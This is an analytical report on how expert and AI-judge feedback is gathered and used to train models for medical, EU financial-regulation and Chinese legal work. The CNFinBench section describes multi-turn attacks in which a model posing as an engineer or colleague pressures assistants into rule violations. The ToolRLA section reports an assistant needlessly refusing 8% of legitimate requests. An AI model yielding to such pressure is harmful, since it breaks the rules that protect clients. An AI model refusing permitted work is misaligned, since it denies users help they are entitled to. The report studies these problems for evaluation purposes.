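Lin Jing, a dermatologist for more than 20 years who works at a top-tier hospital in Zhejiang province, began part-time work on a skin-disease product in May 2025. Doctors saw a photograph with no other information and named the likely disease. Some wrote detailed diagnoses and others a word or two, and they used different names for the same disease. The company paid by the hour but not for time spent reconciling the answers, so two or three hours of work often earned one hour's pay, and Lin left after two weeks.

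In August, under a new manager, the company invited Lin back and trained the doctors and their reviewers together. The work became more efficient, but the trainer told them not to diagnose very rare diseases. Lin turned the job down, and guesses that the rule was meant to avoid long disputes over unusual answers.

Suppose 5 of every 100 photographs show a rare disease that resembles a common one. If every doctor follows the instruction and names the common disease, they agree on all five, and the model learns the wrong answer for those patients. Without the instruction, a few doctors would have named the rare disease, and the doctors would have agreed less often. The company could have solved the naming problem with a standard list of diseases that included the rare ones.

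These interviews show that such practices occur, but not how common they are. People who have left a job may also dwell on its worst parts, and the article includes no response from the companies.

### How US data firms recruit and pay experts

US firms advertise much higher pay, but there is little public evidence about how they check their workers. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors to help AI labs improve their models. OpenAI has also hired former investment bankers to help train its models in financial analysis, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

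Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. Mercor's advertisement for US-licensed physicians, *Doctors for Medical AI Systems*, offered $130 to $150 an hour for six weeks of part-time work, while ClinAlign paid its physicians $24. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, gives rates of $20 to $185 an hour for various other Mercor roles and up to $1,000 at Surge AI for startup chief executives and venture capital partners.

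Typical earnings are probably much lower than these rates suggest. Bloomberg reported that Mercor paid out more than $1.5 million a day, and Mercor has said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. That works out to an average of about $350 per person per week, or less than three hours' work at the physicians' rate. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different reports.

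Mercor screens applicants with an automated video interview, which lasts 20 minutes according to Contrary Research, an investor's research service. One of Mercor's advertisements for physicians requires an active medical licence, but the application consists of a résumé, an AI interview and a form. Mercor may check licences later. An investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), reports that Mercor asked a writer called Katya to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software after her AI interview.

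Katya joined several hundred people who were writing questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Managers called the company that would use the work "the client" and never named it. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled. She accepted her next offer because she was afraid of losing work again, and the training call came 45 minutes after she signed the contract. A worker in that position has little reason to challenge a bad instruction.

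Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) also describes strict non-disclosure agreements at Mercor. These agreements may protect the labs' methods, but they make it harder for a hospital or bank to find out who judged the answers used to train a model it buys.

A credential check at sign-up also doesn't confirm who uses the account later. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found online groups where people buy and sell accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Scale AI's Outlier platform. A firm could correctly verify a doctor's licence and still receive judgments from someone who bought the doctor's account.

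Most of the court cases concern employment status and privacy rather than the quality of feedback. A Texas suit filed in May 2026 accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers as independent contractors (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Clarkson Law Firm brought similar suits for workers against Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that the Surge AI suit alleges that workers lost minimum wage, overtime and rest breaks. Mercor also faced at least seven class actions after a data breach at another company (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). These are allegations, but the privacy cases point to a real difficulty, because checking experts' credentials means holding more of their personal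 data.

Academic studies often rely on small panels too. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated AI answers about health. Panels generally had five members or fewer, usually from a single specialty, and many used grading criteria the researchers had devised themselves.

### AI judges and clinicians in Rwanda

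An AI judge costs little and doesn't get tired. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) tested whether five AI judges would score answers as Rwandan clinicians did. Community health workers wrote questions they might ask a clinician, which local clinicians and five language models then answered. The team sampled 524 cases, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, with about 3,000 answers.

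Six general practitioners with three to five years' experience worked in two groups of three. In each group, two doctors independently rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. If their ratings differed by more than one point, they discussed them with the third doctor until the gap was one point or less. The team dropped 18 cases in which the doctors could not resolve their disagreement.

The AI judges received the same criteria, four examples of human scores and an instruction not to favor long answers. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. In the table, odds below 1 mean the judge was harsher than the doctors and odds above 1 mean it was more lenient. The last column shows how much the odds of a higher score grew with each extra standard deviation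 of answer length.

| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Odds of a higher score than the doctors gave | Effect of length on the odds of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | 0.88 | × 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Above 1 | × 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 0.33 | × 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 5.81 | × 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Above 1 | × 1.98 |
| The doctors | – | – | × 1.20 |

The article's results section credits GPT-5 with two criteria, as here, but its discussion gives one.

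The most expensive AI judge cost about $0.12 per answer, while the doctors received about $9.17. The AI judges were also consistent, with an average weighted kappa of 0.90 when the same model scored the answers again. The average was 0.53 between two different AI judges, 0.32 between two doctors, and 0.22 between an AI judge and a doctor. Krippendorff's alpha, however, was higher for the doctors (0.55) than for the AI judges (0.50), mainly because a few AI judges differed sharply from the rest. Both alphas are below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions, although the doctors had already narrowed their differences through discussion.

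The count of matched criteria is a poor guide to choosing a judge for preference training because it compares average scores, and a judge could match the doctors' average while ranking answers differently. A judge that is equally harsh on every answer can still rank them well. GPT-5 scored much more harshly than the doctors but favored long answers no more than they did. Claude's average scores were closest to the doctors', but it favored length far more, so training on its scores might produce longer answers instead of better ones. Some of that preference may be justified, since longer answers can be more complete.

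None of the AI judges matched the doctors on possible demographic bias, such as assumptions about a patient's sex, ethnicity or income. The doctors marked some answers down, while virtually all the judges gave every answer a perfect score. The study had no independent standard for bias, so it can't show that the doctors were right about each answer. But a criterion on which every answer gets the same score has no influence on training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). High agreement among the AI judges would hide their disagreement with the doctors.

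Combining judges helped only slightly. The best weighted combination matched the doctors on five criteria, while a simple average of all five judges matched them on one. The team chose the weights using the doctors' scores from the same study, so the combination might do worse on new answers. Most judges' scores were further from the doctors' in Kinyarwanda, although GPT-OSS's were closer.

The AI judges were from 2025, and Williams and colleagues didn't fine-tune them or try to improve the prompt. Adding Rwandan clinical guidelines to the prompt might have helped. The judges also had to score broad qualities such as logical reasoning, which is harder than checking HealthBench's specific criteria. Williams and colleagues think groups of AI judges could screen out plainly unsuitable models, but that it is too early to stop using clinicians.

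### How far clinicians agree on an acceptable answer

Clinicians using a common grading tool still disagree often. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) developed a tool that covers ten qualities, including accuracy, safety, recognition of uncertainty and avoidance of manipulation. For each quality, an assessor rates how far they agree that the answer meets the standard, using a four-point scale with no neutral option, or marks it as not applicable. The assessor starts at "strongly disagree" and moves up only if the answer has no flaw that rules out the higher rating, so good features can't offset a serious error in the same quality.

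Fifteen clinicians applied a pilot version to 200 AI outputs and 50 replies from Reddit users whom the forum had tagged as physicians. The material ranged from patients' questions to health videos and letters between doctors. Depending on the task, two clinicians gave the same rating 30.8% to 53.4% of the time. When the team merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and merged the two negative ratings, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. The remaining disagreements were over whether an answer met a standard or, in some cases, whether the standard applied at all.

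Cornelisse and colleagues also report a chance-corrected coefficient, Gwet's AC2, of 0.49 to 0.80. It gives partial credit for near misses, with the credit for two ratings $i$ and $j$ on a four-point scale equal to

$$w_{ij} = 1 - \frac{(i-j)^2}{(4-1)^2}$$

Ratings one step apart therefore earn $1 - 1/9 \approx 0.89$ of full credit. That is reasonable for "agree" and "strongly agree", but "disagree" and "agree" are also one step apart, and in the safety category that step separates an unacceptable answer from an acceptable one. The coefficient can therefore be 0.80 even when raters often disagree about whether an answer is safe. OpenAI reported 71 to 77% agreement among clinicians, which falls within the range for the merged ratings, but the questions and the agreement expected by chance differ.

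All the assessors were investigators on the study and had trained in Australia, so unconnected clinicians from several countries might agree less. Assessors using the tool are supposed to imagine an ideal answer before they score, and 8 of the 15 were only "somewhat confident" that they could. Thirteen found the introductory meeting with worked examples helpful. Such meetings should explain what each rating means without excluding unpopular diagnoses, which Lin's experience shows is a risk.

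### Checks on raters

Licences are the easiest thing to check. A developer can look up each rater in the medical, legal or financial regulator's register and confirm that their specialty fits the task. Because some people sell their accounts, the developer should repeat identity checks during the work. Another option is to recruit through an institution that knows the experts. In Rwanda, the director of clinical services at Butaro District Hospital selected the doctors, according to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, the earlier study that collected their ratings.

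At least two experts should then judge a sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them or how the other experts judged them. In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, a study of advice after a positive HPV test, five gynecology experts independently rated all 90 answers with the models' names removed. If the experts discuss their ratings, they should do so only after submitting them, and the developer should also pay them for the discussion time.

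Double rating can't reveal an error that both experts share, so a developer also needs test items with known answers, mixed in so that raters can't recognize them. For the Chinese projects, these could include a late change of treatment in a long record, an answer that senior specialists consider faultless, and a photograph of a rare disease confirmed by biopsy. The same items, plus answers with a clear demographic bias, would test an AI judge. A handful of items is not enough, because a rater who misses one planted error in five has an 11% chance of catching all 10 in a set of 10, but only about a 0.1% chance of catching all 30 in a set of 30.

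A regulator may want a log of who judged each answer and under which instructions. The log should also record the time taken, the original score and any later change, and, for an AI judge, the model version and the prompt. Williams and colleagues did not record how scores changed after discussion, so they couldn't compare the doctors' first opinions with the consensus. A log also limits the damage from a fraudulent account, because the developer can remove its judgments and retrain the model.

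The developer should keep disagreements in the data and report them separately for each criterion. If two doctors give an answer 5 for safety and two give it 1, the average is 3, the same as if all four had given it a 3. The divided answer needs a senior clinician's review because half the panel thinks it could hurt someone. In preference training, if three of four doctors prefer one answer, the developer can train the model toward a 75% preference instead of treating the choice as unanimous. The 18 cases that the Rwandan doctors could not settle would be worth keeping as a separate test of how a model handles questions on which its judges disagree.

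## Answering questions on EU financial regulation

Banks, payment companies and investors can ask the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) how to apply EU financial rules, and both publish their answers. Developers can compare a model's answers with the published ones, a fixed standard that the infertility plans lacked. In September 2026, Rakhmasari and colleagues at ETH Zurich used more than 2,100 of these questions to build a test and train a small model in four ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) scored highest with the AI judges but produced the worst citations, and all four methods lowered the model's citation scores.

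### What an official answer can settle

The EBA prepares its answers with national supervisors and the European Commission, according to the EBA's *Q&A Implementation Review*. If a question requires an interpretation of EU law, the Commission writes the answer. The EBA's founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), makes the answers non-binding, and the insurance authority EIOPA indicates that ESMA's founding law contains the same article. But the EBA's *Single Rulebook Q&A* page says that supervisors scrutinize how the answers are applied in practice, so a compliance officer would need a good reason to ignore one.

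The answers are therefore a good standard, though not a final one, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively. The EBA also doesn't systematically review old answers when the law changes, so a test built on them could mark a model's answer wrong when it correctly states the current rule.

### How 2,134 questions became 359 pairs

Two open models with 70 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3.3 and the Swiss model Apertus, answered each question. The prompt named the relevant law and gave the background but did not include the law's text, so the answers depended on what the models had learned in training. Three smaller models (Gemma, Qwen and GLM) then compared each answer with the official one and scored it from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, relevance and citation quality. On the EBA questions, Llama averaged 4.57 for relevance but only 2.40 for accuracy,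 where a 2 means several substantive errors.

The judges' scores determined which answer was chosen and which was rejected. All three judges preferred the same answer for 858 of 2,134 questions. The team also required at least one judge to score the two answers 1.5 or more points apart, which left 359 pairs, or 17% of the questions.

Dropping the contested questions removes many pairs in which neither answer was clearly better. But it probably also removes many of the hardest questions, such as those where one answer reached the right conclusion and the other cited the right law. The model learns mostly from pairs where one answer is plainly worse. Instead of dropping the contested pairs, a bank could send them to a compliance lawyer, whose time would be most useful there. Llama wrote 286 of the 359 preferred answers, so a model could also reduce its training loss partly by learning to sound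 like Llama.

The judges agreed fairly well on accuracy, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.68 and 0.78 for each pair. On citation quality, alpha was 0.35 and 0.41 for two of the pairs, but 0.014 for Qwen and GLM, which is almost exactly chance level. Weighted kappa for Qwen and GLM was 0.24. The gap between alpha and kappa suggests that one of the two gave consistently higher marks, because a difference in strictness lowers alpha more than kappa.

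### Making the rejected answers worse

The team added mistakes to the rejected answers to teach the model about specific legal errors. One example is a 2018 question about card payments. EU rules let payment companies skip extra identity checks on small payments, such as contactless payments up to €50. The question was whether companies could use round numbers for these limits in other currencies.

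The EBA answered that companies should convert the limits at the average European Central Bank reference rate. They may round a limit only if the result is unlikely to exceed the euro amount. In September 2018, €50 was worth £44.50 and had been worth as little as £43 in the previous year, so £40 would have been a safe limit. A preference pair based on this answer could use any of four kinds of error.

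| Version | What the answer tells the company |
|---|---|
| Chosen | Convert the limits in Articles 11, 16 and 18 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, and round only to a safe value |
| Rejected: law swap | The same advice and article numbers, but from the Interchange Fee Regulation |
| Rejected: article swap | The same advice and regulation, but Article 20 instead of Article 18 |
| Rejected: invented citation | The same advice, with added support from a regulation that does not exist |
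| Rejected: invented text | The same advice, plus a false exemption for firms with fewer than 50 employees |

In the researchers' own version of this example, the "reference answer" wrongly cites Article 28(3) of DORA, a regulation on digital resilience that the EU adopted four years after the question was asked. The EBA's answer does not mention DORA. The same article appears as a formatting example in the prompt for the 70-billion-parameter models, so one of them may have copied it. The law swap therefore replaces one wrong law with another, and training on the pair would reward citing DORA. The mistake may be limited to the illustration, but a developer should check the chosen answers as carefully as the rejected ones.

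Some of the errors are also too far-fetched for the model to learn much from them through direct preference optimization (DPO). For example, one swapped article number refers to Article 126 of DORA, which has only 64 articles, and one invented regulation is dated 2039.

The study also gives two accounts of how the team made the pairs. In one, the team corrupts a copy of the good answer, so the inserted error is the main difference between the two answers. In the other, the team corrupts the answer that had already been rejected, so the two answers also differ in style, length and overall quality. DPO can lower its loss on those pairs without the model learning anything about citations.

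*Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict form of the first arrangement. Each rejected answer differed from the chosen one in exactly one detail, such as 75 instead of 70 megapascals, or "should" instead of "shall". The two answers are identical up to that detail, so the text before it cancels out of the DPO update and training concentrates on the error. The method reduced the rate of detail errors by 42 to 61% compared with the baselines, on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

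That result may not carry over to FinRegQA-EU. Liu and colleagues used 10,000 training pairs and gave the model the regulations to read, so it could learn a general habit of copying details carefully. A model that answers from memory learns one fact about one regulation when it is trained to choose Article 18 over Article 20, and 359 pairs can cover very few such facts.

### Two opposite ways to weight the pairs

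Besides SFT and ordinary DPO, the ETH team tested two variants of DPO that give some pairs more influence than others. Group robust preference optimization comes from Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. It divides the pairs into groups and minimizes the loss of the group that is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta;\, D_g)$$

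Here $D_g$ is the set of pairs in group $g$. In practice, each group has a weight $\alpha_g$ that grows with its loss $L_g$. In simplified form, each step multiplies $\alpha_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose questions on banking have a loss of 0.5 and questions on securities have a loss of 0.9. With equal starting weights and $\eta = 1$, the weights become 40% and 60% after one step. If the losses stay the same, the weights become 31% and 69% after a second step.

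This could help a bank whose assistant does well on common topics and badly on rare ones. Ramesh and colleagues warn that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance. The ETH study doesn't define its groups, which could be the two regulators, the legal topics or the kinds of error, so it's hard to tell from its result when the method helps.

The other variant, Dr. DPO, is designed for data in which some labels are the wrong way round. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replaced the average DPO loss with

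$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary DPO loss on one pair and $\beta'$ controls how strongly the method discounts suspicious pairs. A pair's weight is proportional to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$, so a high loss reduces its influence. For two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58 at the default $\beta' = 1$. At $\beta' = 0.1$, they are almost exactly 2 and 0, and the second pair has practically no effect.

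Wu and colleagues compared Dr. DPO with DPO on general conversations, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. When they reversed 40% of the labels, the model trained with Dr. DPO identified the preferred answer 58.8% of the time, versus 55.2% for DPO. Without reversed labels, the figures were 66.2% and 63.6%.

Group robust preference optimization gives more weight to groups with high loss, while Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs with high loss because they may be mislabelled. In regulatory work, such a pair may instead reflect a correct but unusual rule, and Dr. DPO would then discount one of the most useful training examples. The ETH pairs had already passed a demanding filter before deliberate errors were added, so Dr. DPO probably had few reversed labels to correct.

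### Higher judge scores, worse citations

The team trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and tested it on 100 questions held out from training. Citation F1 compares the provisions cited in the model's answer with those in the official answer. If a model answers the currency question by citing two of the three correct articles and two wrong provisions, its precision is 2/4, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.57. Five more wrong citations would lower the F1 to 0.33.

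| Version | Judge score, 1 to 5 | Preferred to the untuned model | Citation F1 | Citations per answer | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.959 | – | 0.245 | Not reported | Not reported |
| SFT | 2.281 | 68% | 0.181 | 5.11 | 300 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 49% | 0.229 | 1.59 | 237 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.074 | 50% | 0.223 | 1.93 | 223 |
| Group robust preference optimization | 2.056 | 49% | 0.229 | 1.79 | 200 |
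| DPO on law swaps only | 2.027 | 43% | 0.251 | Not reported | Not reported |

With SFT, the judge's score rose by 0.53 points for staying on topic, 0.42 for citation quality, 0.31 for completeness and only 0.02 for accuracy. Rakhmasari and colleagues attribute SFT's higher overall score almost entirely to citation quality, even though staying on topic improved more. After training, all four main versions averaged about 1.6 for accuracy, on a scale where 1 means that the conclusion contradicts the official answer or is made up, so none of them would be safe to use for compliance work.

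SFT probably taught the small model to cite as densely as much larger models without giving it their knowledge of the law. As a rough estimate, if official answers cite three provisions on average, an SFT answer contains about 0.7 correct citations and 4.4 wrong ones, and a DPO answer about 0.5 and 1.1. SFT may therefore have found slightly more of the right provisions, but a lawyer would have to check four times as many wrong ones. Publishing precision and recall separately would show whether SFT did find more.

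F1 counts a citation as wrong if the official answer omits it, even if the provision is real and relevant. A model can also earn points by repeating a citation from the question. One test question asks whether Article 97(1)(b) of the EU's payment services directive, which requires strong customer authentication, applies when a customer buys on credit and pays by invoice. The official answer, written by the Commission and published by the EBA, is yes, and it cites that article, two definitions and a point in an annex. The model trained with group robust preference optimization answered yes in 24 words and cited only the article named in the question. Measured against all four provisions, its answer earns an F1 of 0.40, well above any version's average. The SFT answer misstated the rule, then tentatively reached the same conclusion, using 415 words and seven citations.

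With only 100 questions, small differences in F1 mean little. If scores for individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, each average has a margin of error of about 0.06. This margin is far larger than the gap between DPO and the untuned model, or the apparent advantage of training on law swaps alone. The drop in F1 after SFT is about as large as the margin, and the jump in the number of citations makes the drop more believable.

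The study's main lesson is therefore about measurement, because a developer who used only the AI judges would have released the SFT version. The same three judges also selected the training pairs, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned to match their preferences. No compliance officer checked the pairs, the judges' scores or the final answers. An expert review of even the 100 test answers would have shown which errors could lead a bank to break the rules. The experiment also provides little information about larger models or about systems that look up the law before answering, although Rakhmasari and colleagues cite evidence that search alone does not prevent unsupported citations.

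### CNFinBench: pressure over several turns

A customer or fraudster can talk an assistant into breaking rules it knows. CNFinBench, a Chinese test that first appeared in December 2025, measures both knowledge of the rules and resistance to this kind of pressure. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes 29 tasks with 11,947 single questions and 321 four-turn conversations in which another model plays an attacker. The tasks range from loan analysis and compliance cases to operating financial software. In the attack conversations, a model starts with 100 points and loses points for each violation according to its severity.

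The team tested 22 models, all now at least a year old. The table shows five of them, with higher scores being better.

| Model | Compliance cases | Single attack on application security | Four-turn attack on application security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 98.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 | 52.4 | 99.9 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0 | 71.8 | 37.6 |
| TouchstoneGPT, trained for finance | 54.4 | 83.5 | 52.3 |
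| Fin-R1, trained for finance | 29.0 | 73.5 | 40.4 |

GPT-5 resisted almost every single-turn attack but did much worse when the pressure continued over several turns. In these longer conversations, the attacker often posed as an engineer or colleague. The models' average number of violations rose from 0.25 in the first turn to 0.95 in the second. On compliance cases, models used legal terms better than they applied the obligations behind them.

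The five finance-trained models did worse overall than the general ones, but most of the finance-trained models are small, so this does not prove that financial training hurts. The test also limited most answers to 512 tokens, which may have cut off models that reason at length. Three AI judges graded the open-ended answers. Unlike the ETH team, Ding and colleagues had three financial experts check 10% of those tasks, and the average kappa between experts and judges was 0.74.

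CNFinBench only tests models, but its results matter for preference data. A pair with one question and two answers cannot teach a model to keep refusing after the third request. A bank would also need pairs from later turns of a conversation, where the right answer depends on what the model has already refused.

### Preference training for financial advice

Investment advice has no official answer because the right product depends on the client. Under EU investment rules, an adviser must ask about the client's knowledge, objectives, risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. US brokers must also act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models based their investment advice mainly on how much risk clients said they would accept and largely ignored whether the clients could bear losses. The models could therefore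 recommend a portfolio of shares to a retiree who is willing to take risks but needs the money next year.

Preference pairs could target this error. The rejected answer would follow the retiree's stated preference, and the chosen answer would explain that the retiree would not have time to recover from a loss next year. *One Size Fits None* does not establish whether fine-tuning would help, and most public research on preference training for investment defines a good answer differently.

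In *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory* (2026), an AI judge compares pieces of market advice after seeing what the market did, with no human labelling. A model with 4 billion parameters outperformed its 235-billion-parameter teacher on prediction and quality of advice. But a reckless recommendation can make money, and the judge may then prefer it to a prudent one. *Aligning Language Models with Investor and Market Behavior for Financial Recommendations* (2025) labels a recommendation desirable if it was profitable and matched the investor's past behavior. A client who has always taken too much risk would therefore keep getting risky recommendations. *Fin-Ally* (2025) comes closer to professional review, because two financial experts checked the GPT-3.5 answers in its DPO data for fairness, accuracy and ethics. Its chatbot aims to give polite, neutral and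 personalized advice, but such advice could still fail a legal test of suitability.

The most relevant deployment is an assistant that helps more than 80 investment advisers look up client and fund information. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, describes its training in three stages. SFT taught the model to use the firm's software. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then rewarded good use of it, with up to one point each for format, correctness and efficiency, and subtracted 10 points for breaking a compliance rule. An otherwise perfect answer that promised a return would therefore score −7, below any answer that followed the rules.

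Fixed rules missed subtler violations, so compliance officers supplied preferences for a final DPO stage. The model wrote four to six answers to each of 2,500 sensitive questions. Two officers judged them and a third settled disagreements, which produced 2,038 preference pairs. In one case, an adviser asked whether a client had made any large recent withdrawals. Before DPO, the model reported a $500,000 withdrawal and speculated that the client was losing confidence in the market. Afterwards, it reported only the withdrawal.

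The first DPO version refused 8% of requests unnecessarily. Adding about 300 pairs that favored a helpful answer over an overcautious one, and doubling the drift coefficient β to 0.2, reduced the rate to 1.5%. Any firm that trains on compliance officers' judgments should expect the same problem, because officers who look only for violations will rarely object to a refusal.

Liu reports that the rate of violations fell from 12% to 0.8%. At 1,200 questions a day, that would still be about ten violations. The earlier system also differed in design, so DPO may not explain the whole drop. The evidence comes from a single author with no stated affiliation, and the firm is unnamed, so outsiders cannot easily check it. The rules cover what the assistant may say, such as not guaranteeing returns or recommending individual shares. They do not cover whether the advice that reached a client was suitable,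 which remained the human advisers' responsibility.

There seems to be no comparable public study of preference training for lending or bank customer service. US lenders must not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and must give rejected applicants specific reasons. The UK's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A lender could have staff choose the clearer of two rejection letters, but a clear letter can still give a reason that played no part in the decision. The lender would therefore need to check each letter against the actual grounds for refusal, and compare outcomes across groups of customers, before using the staff's choices for training.

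## Reward models for Chinese legal work

Some legal tasks, such as reciting an article of a statute, have a single right answer, while others, such as drafting a defence pleading, have many good answers that share little wording. A reward model, which stands in for human judges during training, would have to rank answers to both kinds of task. Two Chinese projects from autumn 2026 examined how well reward models can do this. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 language models and reward models on pairs of legal answers, and large general-purpose models did best. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divided legal quality into three parts and trained a reward model for each. Law students checked the labels in *LegalRewardBench*, while *LexReward* relied on formulas and an AI judge.

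### Five levels of task

Huang and colleagues sorted 41 kinds of task into five levels. The last two columns show how often the most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the better of two answers, first without a reference answer and then with one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Level | Examples | Pairs | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reciting a statute, spotting legal errors | 306 | 91.8% | 94.9% |
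| Understanding | Extracting a timeline from a case file | 228 | 81.4% | 90.1% |
| Analysis | Weighing evidence, identifying disputed issues | 377 | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Decision | Predicting a prison sentence, planning legal work | 296 | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Writing | Drafting indictments and defence pleadings | 124 | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| All | | 1,331 | 86.85% | 91.81% |

### How the pairs were made

About 30 models wrote the answers. People with legal training wrote a rubric for each question based on its reference answer. Fixed rules scored the answers to three of the 41 tasks. In the two sentence-prediction tasks, for example, an answer starts with 100 points and loses one for each month it differs from the court's sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers to the other 38 tasks against the rubrics.

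The team used these scores to select pairs in which the better answer ranked in the top half and scored at least 10% higher than the other. One of five master's students in law then compared the two answers, and the team kept the pair only if the student agreed with the automatic label. The students worked 560 hours, or roughly 20 to 25 minutes per pair, whereas ClinAlign's physicians had about one minute per task.

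The students agreed with the automatic label 79.9% of the time, so the team probably discarded about one pair in five. The discarded pairs may have included both the scorer's mistakes and many close cases on which lawyers would disagree. The benchmark therefore tests fairly clear preferences. Every label in it originally came from a fixed rule or from Gemini.

Two students independently judged 5% of the pairs. They agreed 79.2% of the time, or 83.9% excluding ties, and the second figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.68 if chance agreement is 50%. If the sample came from the final 1,331 pairs, it contained only about 67, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Agreement was highest on writing tasks, at 96%, although those documents were the longest and hardest to compare. For these tasks, the students could also read the automatic scorer's reasons for each score, and reading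 the same explanation makes two people more likely to agree.

### General models and general reward models

Claude Opus 4.7 matched the labels 86.85% of the time and GPT-5.5 83.66%. The best reward model trained on general preferences matched them 78.25% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law.

Their own results support a milder conclusion. The specialized reward models all had 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the leading general models are far larger. A fairer test compares each reward model with the language model it started from.

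| Starting model | Prompted as an AI judge | Reward models built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 78.1% and 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 67.0%, 68.9% and 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2% | 71.4% |

Six of the seven reward models did better than their starting models, so training on general preferences usually helped with legal answers too, but it didn't make up for the difference in size between small reward models and large language models. A developer who can pay for a large model to judge every answer should use one, but one who needs millions of cheap scores may still prefer a small reward model to prompting a small language model.

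Training a model on law did not ensure that it judged well either. LegalOne-8B, a model specialized in Chinese law, scored 74.68% overall. It did well on knowledge (83.5%) but was close to guessing on writing (54.8%).

The benchmark's ranking predicts how useful the models are for selecting answers, at least on a small scale. Huang and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model write four answers to each of 100 questions from two other legal tests, and ten models from the ranking each picked the answer they judged best. The models' order by resulting score almost exactly matched their order on the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.976. But the best selector raised the average score only from 51.0 to 54.3, because it could choose only from the small model's answers.

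### What a reference answer adds

Huang and colleagues tested five models with reference answers, which raised the accuracy of all five. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.7%, and even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 86.1%, nearly as high as Claude's score without a reference.

Part of this gain comes from how the team built the benchmark. The rubrics came from the same reference answers, so a model given a rubric sees part of the marking scheme. In one example, a court sentenced a man to 16 months for running an unlicensed clinic. The chosen answer predicted 18 months and the rejected one 30. A model given the real sentence can pick the right answer by subtraction alone. But the relevant article of China's Criminal Law allows up to three years for this offence, so 30 months would also have been lawful. As with the infertility charts, the label rewards agreement with one past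 decision.

References were less reliable for writing. They helped Claude and GPT-5.2 but lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, perhaps because those models penalized good drafts that differed from the reference. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes the same problem in German exams. German law requires examiners to accept a defensible solution even if it differs from the model answer, but an AI judge with a single reference may mark such a solution wrong.

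Asking the models to write their own rubrics before judging did not help consistently. Claude's accuracy fell by about one point and Kimi K2.5's by nearly nine. Huang and colleagues suggest that these rubrics were too generic and gave more weight to qualities such as clarity than to the legal issue in the question.

### Attempts to train a legal reward model

Huang and colleagues then tried to train better legal reward models. They collected about 39,000 questions, mostly from judicial exams, and had two models write six answers to each. GPT-5.2 scored these against the reference answer, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. They trained two types of reward model. One outputs a score, while the other writes a verdict and is trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which rewards it for choosing correctly.

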